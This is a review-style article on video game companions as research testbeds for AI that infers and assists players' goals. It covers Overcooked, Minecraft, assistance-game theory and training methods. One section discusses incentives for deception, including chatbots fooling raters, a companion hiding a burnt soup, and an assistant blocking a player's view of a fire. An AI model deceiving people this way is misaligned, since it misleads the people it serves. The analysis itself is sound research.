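# Video game companions as testbeds for AI that infers and helps with players' goals

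## Game companions and the games used to study them

A game companion is an AI-controlled character or voice in a video game that is on the player's side. In one example, a player in the building game Minecraft lays a line of blocks to mark the outline of a house. The companion, which has no plan of the house and no instructions, then digs out the foundation while the player keeps building. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that behaves this way with real players, in a simplified version of Minecraft where only the player can see the finished design. In this literature, an assistant is an agent whose purpose is to advance a person's goal, even one the person has never stated. Researchers also hope to build such assistants outside games, such as a programming partner that works out what a piece of code is for.

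Commercial games have had companions for decades, but most of them don't infer the player's goals. Navi, the fairy in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (1998), marks enemies and gives advice that the developers wrote in advance. Alyx Vance, who accompanies the player through much of *Half-Life 2* (2004), is a far more elaborate character, but she also follows rules written by designers. Squad games often add a command wheel, a circular menu of orders such as "follow me" or "hold this position". Scripts and hand-written rules still control most characters in real-time games. *What Can I Do for You* (Zhang, Zhao and Simeone, 2026) attributes this to the practical difficulty of training and deploying learning agents across many different games.

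Two newer kinds of partner are not scripted. Researchers train some on recorded or simulated play, as with the Minecraft assistant. Others use a language model to talk with the player, listening to the player or watching the screen, and game companies have begun to test such teammates with the public. *CoPlay* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a talking companion as one that sees the same screen as the player and helps without taking the controls. A companion's warning is useless once the player has committed to a move, whereas a commentator speaks to an audience and can be late.

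A game companion should stay silent most of the time. Pan and colleagues collected 818 videos from nine games, and moments that called for an unprompted remark made up 7.4% of the running time overall and 0.8% in the farming game *Stardew Valley*. The model they trained gave sound advice with fitting encouragement on 34.3% of advice questions. The best of eight general-purpose models did so on 14.5%, though extended reasoning was switched off wherever the provider allowed it. Since the videos are recordings, the test cannot show whether a remark would have changed what the player did next.

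### Coordination, inference and commands

Talk of "helpful" companions tends to run together three abilities that a system can have separately.

Cooking games require players to coordinate on a goal they both know. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes two cooks who both want to deliver soup. The human stands near the plates and a finished soup, and the AI cook faces a pot that still lacks an onion. The quickest plan is for the human to fetch the onion while the AI delivers the soup, but the human naturally reaches for a plate. If the AI expects perfect play, it goes for a plate too, and nobody fills the pot even though both cooks know the goal.

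Goal inference means using what a person does and says to estimate what they are trying to achieve. In the usual example, a player building a house in Minecraft knows where the roof and windows will go, but the assistant has to infer this from only the blocks placed so far.

Carrying out a stated command differs from inferring a goal because the player has said what the goal is. *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (Szlam, Gray and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a player who asks for a tower 15 blocks tall with a giant smiley on top. The helper has to know what a tower and a smiley are, how to count to 15 and what "on top" means. *CraftAssist Instruction Parsing* (2019) lists the kinds of commands one such helper can take, including moving, building, digging, copying and undoing. Commands can still require inference. When the player in Szlam and colleagues' example interrupts with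 "wait, stop, make every other block red", the helper must work out that "stop" does not mean giving up on the tower.

A test of one ability is weak evidence about the others. For example, an agent can coordinate very well with the partner it trained with and badly with anyone else, so the informative test is zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner it never met in training, with no time to practise together. Success in competitive games is no substitute, because an opponent's mistakes help the agent while a partner's mistakes hurt both players. In a small example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent in a competitive game plans for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In a game with a shared reward, the agent heads for the outcome worth 8, but its partner takes the wrong turn and both get 1, the worst result available.

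To test goal inference, researchers have to hide the goal from the assistant, draw it from a large set, and measure how much work the assistant saves compared with the player building alone. Even then, some help is only weak evidence that the assistant inferred the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that digging a foundation, as in the opening example, takes hardly any knowledge of the particular house, whereas adding the final decorations takes a great deal. Help that would have been wrong for a different house is better evidence. At one point their assistant builds the walls too tall, and after the player breaks a single block, it removes the rest of the excess. This is stronger evidence than the foundation because the right height depends on this player's design.

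Commands are the easiest to score, since one can count how many the companion carries out as the player intended. In a pilot with ten volunteers, Zhang, Zhao and Simeone recorded 48 spoken orders to a companion in a virtual-reality puzzle game, and the companion executed 46 correctly at the first attempt. It had two physical actions, walking to a stone and pushing it. The result is good evidence that speech control works in that puzzle, but the pilot did not test whether a companion can decide for itself what would help.

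### The Overcooked kitchen

Much of the research on coordination uses Overcooked-AI, which Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified version of the commercial cooking game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, tip it onto a plate and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns 20 points, which both cooks share. Onions and plates come from dispensers that never run out. At every timestep a cook picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. A standard game lasts 400 timesteps.

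Five layouts recur throughout the literature. The descriptions below draw on Carroll and colleagues and on *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023).

| Layout | Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared room with a single pot | Not bumping into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate areas, each with everything needed for soup | Taking the jobs that are quickest from one's own side |
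| Coordination Ring | A ring-shaped kitchen | Getting between opposite corners without blocking the partner |
| Forced Coordination | Two separate areas, neither sufficient for a delivery | Agreeing on a joint plan, since nobody can serve alone |
| Counter Circuit | A ring around a long central table | Noticing that passing onions across the table beats carrying them round |

Each soup earns 20 points. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* that their agent, playing with unfamiliar AI partners, averaged 182.3 points in Cramped Room, or about nine soups, and 62.7 in Forced Coordination, or about three. The agent and the test were the same in both kitchens, so the difference comes from the layout, and scores from different layouts are not comparable.

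### Minecraft and the open choice of goals

Minecraft is a natural place to study goal inference because players decide what to build, so the goal an assistant needs to know exists only in the player's head. The game's world is a three-dimensional grid in which every cell holds air or one of a few hundred kinds of block, and players build by placing and removing blocks. In "survival" mode they must gather materials and can come to harm, while in "creative" mode they have every material from the start and can fly. Szlam and colleagues mention temples, rollercoasters and whole cityscapes among the things people build, often together while talking by text chat.

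Experiments narrow this freedom a good deal. Laidlaw and colleagues use a space of 11 by 10 by 10 cells and ten block types, counting air. The player builds a house that the researchers have chosen from a collection and shown only to the player. The number of possible goals is still on the order of 10<sup>400</sup>, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies of this kind, so an assistant cannot simply list the candidate houses and eliminate them one by one.

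### How a partner learns

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. It can be a large neural network that nobody can read, or something easier to understand. Zhang, Liang and colleagues write theirs as a tree of if-then rules, where one part predicts what the partner will do and another chooses the response.

Reward is the number that training is meant to increase. In Overcooked-AI, it is 20 points for a delivery. In the Minecraft building game, it is plus one for each correct change to a block and minus one for each wrong change. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to turn a reward into a policy. The agent plays many games, at first more or less at random, and an algorithm raises the odds of the actions that tended to lead to reward. The method is called self-play when copies of the agent also play as its partner. Self-play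 is attractive because it needs no human data, but its drawback is that the agent never practices with a human.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy without reward, by copying what recorded human players did in each situation. Carroll and colleagues had roughly 16 recordings of two people cooking together for each kitchen. Some of the resulting clones got stuck, repeating the same useless move or walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that forced a random step whenever this happened.

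Such a clone can serve as a human model, a program that predicts or imitates how people act and that researchers use to train or test an assistant. Real players are slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning takes far more games than any group of volunteers would play. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in half and made two clones from each kitchen's data, one as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for a human at test time. The split keeps an agent from learning the quirks of the clone it will be tested with. But the test partner is still a program, and both clones miss any behavior that the recordings don't include.

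### Why use games at all

Help is hard to study in an office or a home because nobody has a full record of what happened, the person's goal is vague, and a bad guess by the assistant may do real damage. In a game, the software can log every move by both sides, so researchers can replay the moment when an assistant went wrong. A misplaced block takes only one action to remove. Researchers can also measure the outcome by counting soups delivered or blocks that match the plan, and they can give every participant the same virtual kitchen or house.

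Games also attract willing participants. Minecraft had 91 million monthly players in October 2018, and Szlam and colleagues counted on players enjoying an assistant enough to teach it if its mistakes were amusing. The remaining obstacle is mostly building the software to run experiments with people. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) argue that most AI evaluations measure systems in isolation, partly because every team that wants human partners has to build its own networking, waiting rooms and data collection. Their software turns a simulated game into an experiment that people can join from a web browser.

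A serious objection to using games as testbeds is that researchers may build too much of the solution into them. A companion in the real world has to see what is going on, decide what matters, act in time and guess what the person wants, but an experiment can do any of these for it without making this obvious. In the puzzle game of Zhang, Zhao and Simeone, the game engine gives the language model the position of every stone, so the model never has to look at the scene. An experiment can also give the AI extra time to think. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, cite a test with 100 small games in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 75% when the game paused for it to think and 9% when the game kept running. They argue that every study should state what the game supplies and what is left to the AI, and it is hard to disagree when the gap is that large.

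Some of this scripting is deliberate. Szlam and colleagues say they do not regard it as cheating to script path-finding or building, because they want to study how an assistant understands a request and would rather not spend years on how it builds. That seems reasonable as long as nobody treats the results as evidence about the scripted parts.

A game may not measure what researchers think it does. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, asked why self-play agents do badly in Overcooked-AI with partners from other training runs. In the Counter Circuit layout, their agents averaged 163 points with the partner they had trained with and 59 with unfamiliar partners. When the researchers started the training games from a wider range of positions, still without introducing new partners, the score with unfamiliar partners rose to 140. Most of the failure therefore came from unfamiliar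 positions and had little to do with understanding a partner. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is a poor benchmark for zero-shot coordination. In that game, both cooks can see the whole kitchen and know the recipe, whereas the successor limits what each cook can see and hides the recipe from some of them. However, the tests paired AI agents only with each other, and people may well behave in unfamiliar ways that a wider range of starting positions does not cover.

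*Game2Real-Bench* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images, notes that games have explicit rules and verifiable outcomes, but that studies usually assess only indirectly whether skill in a game carries over to real-world tasks.

Luo and colleagues treat results with simulated humans, with independently trained agents and with actual players as distinct tests. The same caution applies more widely, to six kinds of evidence about companions:

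| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | What would an ideal assistant do, given stated assumptions about the player? | Whether real players fit the assumptions |
| Simulation | Does a training method work with program partners, and which part of it matters? | How the agent fares with people |
| Trials with human players | Do people score higher, do less work or like the partner better? | Other games, other players and longer use |
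| Tests outside games | Does the method or the skill carry over to another task? | Tasks unlike the one tested |
| Deployed products | Can a companion run in a commercial game, and how do players take to it? | What caused any change, unless the company ran a controlled comparison |
| Studies of engagement and manipulation | Does a companion serve the player's goal, or an engagement objective such as time played, return visits or spending? | How common the problem is in products that nobody outside the company has examined |

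## Theory: inferring a player's goal and deciding when to help

When a player walks towards the onions, a companion can guess that the player is making onion soup and start fetching ingredients, or wait to see where the player goes next. The better choice depends on how players with different goals behave and how much harm a wrong guess would do. The theory of assistance gives a way to calculate the better choice from these two factors.

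### The assistance game

An assistance game is a formal two-player game in which person and assistant share one reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by these parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world. In a kitchen, a state records where both cooks stand, what they hold and what is in each pot.
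- *A*<sub>H</sub> and *A*<sub>A</sub>, the actions open to the human and to the assistant, which need not be the same.
- *T*, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ, the set of possible goals. One of them, θ, is the real one. The human sees θ and the assistant does not.
- *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>A</sub>; θ), the reward that both players receive.
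- *P*<sub>0</sub>, the probability of each starting state and goal, which both players know.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At every step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The assistant's choice may depend on everything it has observed so far, but not on θ. A human policy π<sub>H</sub> and an assistant policy π<sub>A</sub> together earn a joint expected return:

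*J*(π<sub>H</sub>, π<sub>A</sub>) = E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t−1</sup> *R*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>H,t</sub>, *a*<sub>A,t</sub>; θ) ]

The E stands for an average over goals, starting states and chance events, so an assistant can have a high average return and still be useless to a player with a rare goal.

An assistant that shares a person's reward should help the person get what they want, not want the same thing for itself. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot learns from people's behavior in the morning that they want coffee. Its objective should be for them to get coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

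### The player as part of the environment

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a person who picks a goal, such as a dish to cook, from a finite list and then takes turns with an assistant. The assistant can see every action but not the goal, and it may choose to do nothing. The model takes the person's policy as given and doesn't require it to be a good one. It also assumes that the person ignores the assistant's presence and beliefs.

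Once the human policy is fixed, the assistant can treat the player's next move as a chance event whose probabilities depend on the state and the goal, rather than as another agent's decision. One can therefore include the player's moves in *T*, add θ to the state as a part the assistant cannot see, and treat each move as evidence about θ. This turns the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning when some relevant facts are hidden. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the general proof of this equivalence to Shah and colleagues (2020), and they relied on it to train their Minecraft assistant with a fixed human model. Solving the POMDP gives the best possible partner for that particular human policy, with no guarantee of how well it will help someone who plays differently.

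Fern and colleagues proved that solving the problem exactly is PSPACE-complete, even when nothing in the world happens by chance, so no fast general method is known. Their proof uses an unusual player, whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

They got a much better result by assuming that the player is competent, always accepts useful help and loses nothing by ignoring useless help. For example, the assistant might be a doorman who opens one of four doors in the hope that the player needs that one. The assistant should choose the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible. Every wrong guess then eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so with equally likely goals the number of wrong guesses is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. That limit is three for eight recipes, but about 1,300 for the 10<sup>400</sup>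 possible houses in the Minecraft game, which is more than the number of cells in the building space. A guarantee of this kind is useful only if the assistant starts with a good idea of which goals are likely.

### Estimating the goal from the player's actions

Goal inference in these models is an application of Bayes' theorem. Let *P*(*g*) be the assistant's belief in goal *g* before the latest action, and let π<sub>H</sub>(*a* | *s*, *g*) be the probability that a player with that goal takes action *a* in state *s*. After seeing *a*, the belief becomes

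*P*(*g* | *a*) = *P*(*g*) π<sub>H</sub>(*a* | *s*, *g*) / Σ<sub>g′</sub> *P*(*g*′) π<sub>H</sub>(*a* | *s*, *g*′)

The denominator only makes the beliefs add up to one. All the real content sits in π<sub>H</sub>, the human model.

In an invented example, a player in a kitchen is equally likely to want onion soup or tomato soup. A player who wants onion soup steps towards the onions with probability 0.8, and a player who wants tomato soup does so with probability 0.3, perhaps to get around a counter. After one such step, the probability that the player wants onion soup is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 0.73. Each further step towards the onions multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, so the probability rises to 0.88 after two steps and 0.95 after three.

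Fern and colleagues derive figures like 0.8 and 0.3 by assuming that people are roughly rational. They compute *Q*(*a*, *s*, *g*), the value of taking action *a* and then playing perfectly towards *g*, and set the probability of *a* in proportion to exp(*K* × *Q*). They then adjust the estimate as they watch the real person. If *K* is zero, the modeled player acts at random, and if *K* is very large, the player never makes a mistake. A very large *K* is dangerous because one careless step gives the true goal a probability close to zero, which takes a great deal of later evidence to correct.

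The assistant's beliefs can be badly wrong even when its arithmetic is right. Suppose the plates are next to the onions, so players who want tomato soup also walk that way with probability 0.7. Three steps towards the onions should then give a belief of 0.60, but an assistant that still uses 0.3 will get 0.95. Consecutive steps also tend to share a cause. A player who has decided to fetch a plate first takes all three steps for that reason, but a model that uses only the current state and goal counts them as three independent pieces of evidence.

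When goals are open-ended, the system also has to generate candidate goals. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose a few possible goals with a probability for each. Training rewards the model for proposing goals that make the person's observed actions likely, and for not settling on one too soon. This requires no labels of the person's actual goal, but a planner or another language model has to estimate how likely the actions are, so the method still depends on a model of how people act.

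### When to step in

To decide whether to help, the companion has to weigh the likely benefit of helping against the likely harm. In the invented kitchen, suppose correct help saves the player 10 seconds and wrong help wastes 15. If *p* is the probability the companion assigns to onion soup, helping with onions saves an average of 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) seconds, which is positive when *p* is above 0.6.

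After one step *p* is 0.73, so helping now is worth 3.2 seconds, which is better than doing nothing. The assistant can also watch one more step. Suppose the delay cuts the saving from 10 seconds to 9. There is a 66% chance that the player steps towards the onions again, and then helping is worth 6.0 seconds. Otherwise *p* drops to 0.43 and the assistant should leave both ingredients alone, which is worth zero. Watching is worth 0.66 × 6.0, or 4.0 seconds, on average, so the assistant should wait. Waiting lowers the chance of wrong help from 27% to 8%, which outweighs the lost second and the occasional missed opportunity to help.

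If every further step of watching costs another second, the comparison soon turns around:

| Steps seen towards the onions | Belief in onion soup | Saving if the guess is right | Value of helping now | Value of watching one more step, then deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 10 s | 3.2 s | 4.0 s |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9 s | 6.0 s | 5.2 s |
| 3 | 0.95 | 8 s | 6.8 s | 5.9 s |

The assistant should help after the second step. The 6.8 seconds in the last row don't justify waiting for a third, because the player may not take it.

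Real assistants rarely have time for the full calculation, and the two shortcuts that Fern and colleagues used err in opposite directions. QMDP values each action as if the goal will become clear immediately afterwards. In the invented kitchen, it overvalues waiting because a sure saving always appears to be available at the next step, so the assistant does not help until the fourth step. Policy rollout assumes that the assistant will act now and never again. Waiting then appears to have no value, so the assistant helps after the first step.

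Fern and colleagues compared these two shortcuts in a cooking game with eight recipes and 12 graduate students. The rollout version, which was more eager to help, cut the players' actions by 64%, compared with 54% for the version that waited. Both reductions are relative to a computed figure for perfect unaided play, and no group played alone. These results don't show that eagerness is best in general, because mistakes in this game did little harm. Most actions carried a penalty of only one point, the player could put a wrong ingredient back, and the researchers had barred the assistant from pouring anything into the bowl because nobody could undo it.

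Two early sidekicks for commercial-style games differ in the same way. CAPIR (2011) divided a game level into subtasks, estimated which one the player was pursuing and chose the action with the best average value across the subtasks. POMCoP (2012), built for a cooperative chase game, planned over its own future beliefs, so it could estimate the value of asking the player a question or waiting for the player to show their intentions.

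An assistant can also be useful before it knows the goal. Both soups need a plate, so it can fetch one while it watches. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of acting on an uncertain belief in a puzzle game of doors, keys and gems. One minimizes the expected cost across all the likely goals. The other pursues a single goal, picked at random in proportion to its probability. Averaging across goals works better when the assistant's beliefs are sound. When the fastest route to the most likely gem would have put another gem out of reach, the averaging assistant kept both reachable, which the random one did not always do. But averaging offers little protection when the beliefs are wrong. In one type of puzzle, the inference was wrong in a single case, and there the averaging assistant failed while the random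 one sometimes helped.

### Players who act to teach

Someone who knows that an assistant is watching has a reason to behave differently. Fern and colleagues leave this out by design, since they treat the player as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the human choose a policy too. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from their behavior by assuming that they pursue it efficiently.

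That assumption fails in a small example about office supplies. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, they should make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. A robot that assumes efficient behavior then concludes that they clearly prefer staples and makes 90, worth 45.9 to them. If the person makes one of each instead, they get 1.00, and the robot concludes that they are indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.02 gains them 4.1. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55 to them, although an efficient worker would do so only at exactly 0.5.

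Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot estimated the reward more accurately, and then performed better, when simulated humans chose informative routes than when simulated experts headed straight for the best spot. It did best when it assumed the human was fairly rational but not perfect. It learned nothing if it assumed the human acted randomly, and if it assumed perfection, too many different goals would have led to the same route.

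Doing nothing is sometimes the clearest way for a person to signal a goal. In a cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the computed best strategy has the human skip a turn, because picking up any ingredient would probably point the robot to the wrong recipe. A robot that expects efficient cooking would see only a wasted turn, but one that expects to be taught can interpret the wait correctly. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) calls the human pedagogic, for choosing actions partly for what they reveal, and the robot pragmatic, for interpreting them on that basis.

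The theory finds the best pair of policies as if someone could program both players beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit this is impossible with real people. How a person and an assistant would arrive at matching policies is a separate problem. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study players who meet repeatedly, and give the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven limit on how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies in hindsight.

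### Settling the goal in one move

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games in which a single informative move gives the assistant all the information it needs to help. In their example, a person and a robot build a four-block shape together, either wide or tall. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one.

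Suppose a person wants the wide shape, but the robot starts with a belief of only 0.2 that they do. The person puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes efficient behavior, its belief in the wide shape rises only to 0.33, because a person who wanted the tall shape could have placed either of the two remaining blocks first. The robot then puts the last block on top, completing the tall shape. It would also have completed the tall shape if the person had started with a block on top, so the person has no way to get the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac show that this happens whenever the starting belief is below one third, and that assuming a more rational person does not help.

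They fix this by adding one round in which the person and the robot reason about each other. A person who expects to work with this simple robot knows that it occasionally makes mistakes. If the person wants the tall shape, a block on top is slightly safer than one at the side, because it leaves the robot in no doubt. A side block must therefore come from someone who wants the wide shape. A robot that reasons this way goes from 0.2 to certainty after one move and completes the right shape.

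Lazarski and Fisac prove that this one round already gives the best possible pair of policies when every goal has its own moves that signal it and the person gives up nothing by signaling. Checking these two conditions takes no longer than planning for a known goal. The proof also requires a list of goals that contains the real one, starting beliefs that both sides know, and a person who reasons without error. The last requirement is demanding because the signal depends on the top block's advantage over the side block. That advantage shrinks exponentially as the simple robot becomes more reliable, so real people might not notice it. The proof doesn't cover the office supplies example, where the person gave up 0.02 by teaching.

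By "corrigible", Lazarski and Fisac mean that the person can steer the robot to any goal on the list, regardless of the robot's initial beliefs. In AI safety, the word usually has a broader meaning, which includes letting people correct a system or switch it off. The theorem does not cover switching the robot off.

The method has been checked only by computation on the block example, and it can do badly when the player isn't trying to teach. If the starting belief in the wide shape is still 0.2, but people who want the tall shape place either block first at random, the pragmatic robot misreads half of them and finishes the wrong shape 40% of the time. The simple robot is wrong only for people who want the wide shape, or 20% of the time. The pragmatic robot makes fewer mistakes if fewer than a quarter of the people who want the tall shape start at the side. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge earlier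 work that raised this kind of worry, and answer that a pragmatic robot still gives people more control over the outcome. That is a fair reply, since the people it fails could have got their shape by starting at the top, while the people the simple robot fails had no such option, but players have to know about the convention to benefit from it.

### Helping without guessing the goal

A rival approach does away with goal inference. It has the assistant widen what the player can do, whatever the player wants. The usual measure is empowerment, the largest amount of information that a person's next few actions can carry about the state they end up in:

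*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

Here *A* is the person's sequence of actions, *S*′ is the resulting state, *I* is the information that *A* and *S*′ give about each other, and the maximum is taken over all the ways of choosing the actions. In a game without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can bring about. A cook who is blocked by the assistant and can reach four states has an empowerment of 2 bits. If the assistant steps aside and the cook can reach 16 states, it rises to 4 bits.

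This approach is appealing because the assistant only needs to know how the game works. It does not need a list of goals, which might omit the real one, or a theory of how goals lead to actions, which might be wrong. *AvE* (2020) uses a simpler stand-in, the spread of outcomes the person can reach within a set time, as part of the assistant's reward. According to a NeurIPS reviewer, the method did better than assistants with goal inference in a grid world and a spacecraft-landing game, and people who used it noticed its help. The meta-review recommended acceptance but called the test environments simplistic.

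Finishing a task usually closes off options. Once three onions are in the pot, tomato soup is no longer possible there, so an assistant that maximizes only empowerment has a reason to leave the last onion on the counter. The measure also gives no extra weight to states that matter, so a hundred places to put down a plate count for more than a single way to deliver a soup.

Empowering one player can also harm another. Suppose two people share a kitchen with one clean plate, and the assistant works to empower only one of them. It can do so by keeping the plate within that player's reach or by moving the other cook out of the way. The other cook may then be unable to serve anything, and the assistant's objective doesn't count that loss. An objective that adds up both people's empowerment does count it, but then somebody has to decide how to weigh one person's freedom against the other's, and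 the assistant may do less for the player it was meant to help.

Empowerment and goal inference are related. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an assistance game in which the assistant learns the true reward after a delay. Until then, its best policy balances the reward it expects under its current beliefs against its ability to pursue many possible rewards later. A good goal-inferring assistant therefore keeps options open while it is unsure. This also suggests when it should commit to one option. In the soup kitchen, the assistant should keep the pot free while both soups are still likely, then fill it once it is confident enough about which one the player wants. An assistant without beliefs about the player's goals can't tell when to make that switch.

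### Does a shared reward remove the incentive to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues claim that assistance games also remove an incentive to deceive people. Developers train most chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters like, so a chatbot can earn reward by fooling a rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's true goal, so the assistant gains nothing by merely looking helpful. For example, a companion trained on players' approval might hide a burnt soup, but hiding it would earn no reward if the companion were rewarded for soups delivered.

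This is correct about the incentive to win approval. It holds most clearly in training, where the simulator has the recipe or blueprint and can calculate the true reward. After release, nobody gives the companion θ, so it has to act on its estimate. If the developers then keep training it on players' ratings, they bring back the incentive to win approval.

An assistant with the right goal can still have a reason to hide things from the player if its model of the player is wrong. Suppose a small fire starts behind the player, and the assistant can put it out in five seconds. The model predicts that a player who sees the fire will panic and lose 20 points, so the assistant's best response is to block the player's view, for the sake of the player's own score. This deceives the player even if the model is right, and if the player would have calmly helped, the deception has no benefit. *Observation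 Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues) proves that when each side sees only part of the world, the best assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even if the human plays optimally. The general claim that assistance games remove the incentive for deception is therefore too strong.

The guarantee also weakens when the true goal is missing from Θ. Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability that starts at zero, so if the player wants mushroom soup and Θ contains only onion and tomato, the assistant may become very confident in a wrong goal. Θ may also omit a preference for honesty. Many players would rather lose a few seconds than have a companion hide things from them, but if every θ counts only soups, the assistant has no reason to respect that preference.

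Some players don't have a settled goal. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a robot that helps someone choose among options whose payoffs the person is still discovering. Methods that assume each choice is nearly optimal for the person's preferences can fail here. For example, a new player might try every weapon once, and the assistant would take each one for a favorite. The standard definition also fixes θ before play begins, so these proofs don't cover a companion that changes what the player wants, for instance by making them keener to keep playing.

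## Simulation experiments: training partners for cooking and goal-guessing games

The theory of assistance takes the player's policy as given, but anyone training a companion needs a source for it. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained each cooking agent for a billion steps, which would take over six years of non-stop play at the pace of their later trial with people. The partner in training is therefore nearly always a program, and much of the research on cooking games is about which program to use.

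### How self-play creates private habits

The cheapest partner is a copy of the agent itself. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, both cooks can circle clockwise or both can circle counterclockwise, and either works equally well. They block each other only if they go in opposite directions. Self-play settles the matter roughly as follows:

1. The copies start out moving more or less at random, and neither direction earns more than the other.
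2. By luck, a few early deliveries come while both are moving clockwise, so the algorithm raises the odds of moving clockwise. Both copies change, since they share one policy.
3. With the partner usually going clockwise, a counterclockwise step now causes more collisions and earns less, so the algorithm makes it rarer still.
4. Eventually the agent almost never meets a partner coming the other way, and it has no chance to learn what to do about one.

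The problem doesn't show up in training, because the pair scores as well as any pair could. But another training run may settle on counterclockwise. In a kitchen with three such choices, each equally likely to go either way, agents from separate runs would agree on all three only one time in eight.

Carroll and colleagues saw these habits cause trouble when the agents played with people. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents kept walking into the human until the human gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot, so when the human filled the bottom one, the agent waited for soup from a pot that nobody was filling. The same problem occurs in the card game Hanabi, where agents that trained together came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

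Habits learned in self-play sometimes work with people. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), the self-play convention suited about half of the situations in Coordination Ring where the choice of convention mattered.

### Training with a human model

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues set out to measure how much worse agents cooperate when they train without a model of human players. For each kitchen, they trained some agents by self-play, others in a population of three that played with one another, and another with a behaviour clone, a model trained to imitate human players. They then tested every agent with a separate clone used for testing.

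The self-play agents scored very well with their own copies, but with the test clone they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The agent that had trained with a clone generally beat both, but scored lower than an agent trained with the test clone itself, which served as an upper limit.

A new agent trained with a competent clone often learns to do little and let the clone earn the points. Carroll and colleagues avoided this in most kitchens by starting with self-play and gradually phasing in the clone.

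They also ran a trial with 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the best of the others in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adjusted to them, which the clone cannot do.

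The result also depends on which games one counts. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, many because the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would fail. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). This matters for game companions because many players will test a new one in the same way.

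The clone's benefit might instead come from its erratic play, which leads the agent into a wider range of positions and could help even if the clone were nothing like a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because agents trained in a population had the same problem as self-play agents. But they acknowledged that training on a wide enough set of positions might recover most of the loss.

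### Training with a varied population

Fictitious Co-Play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, needs no human data. It first trains 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents differ only in the random starting values of their networks, but each may settle on different habits. The method saves a snapshot of every agent before training, when it earns half its final score, and at the end, which gives a pool of 96 partners ranging from unskilled to expert. A new agent then plays each game with a partner drawn at random from the pool. The partners have stopped learning, so only the new agent can adapt.

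Strouse and colleagues tested which parts of this method mattered by removing or adding one at a time. The table gives the average number of soups per 540-step game across five kitchens.

| Training partners | With a human clone | With unfamiliar self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Without early snapshots | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Full method plus varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
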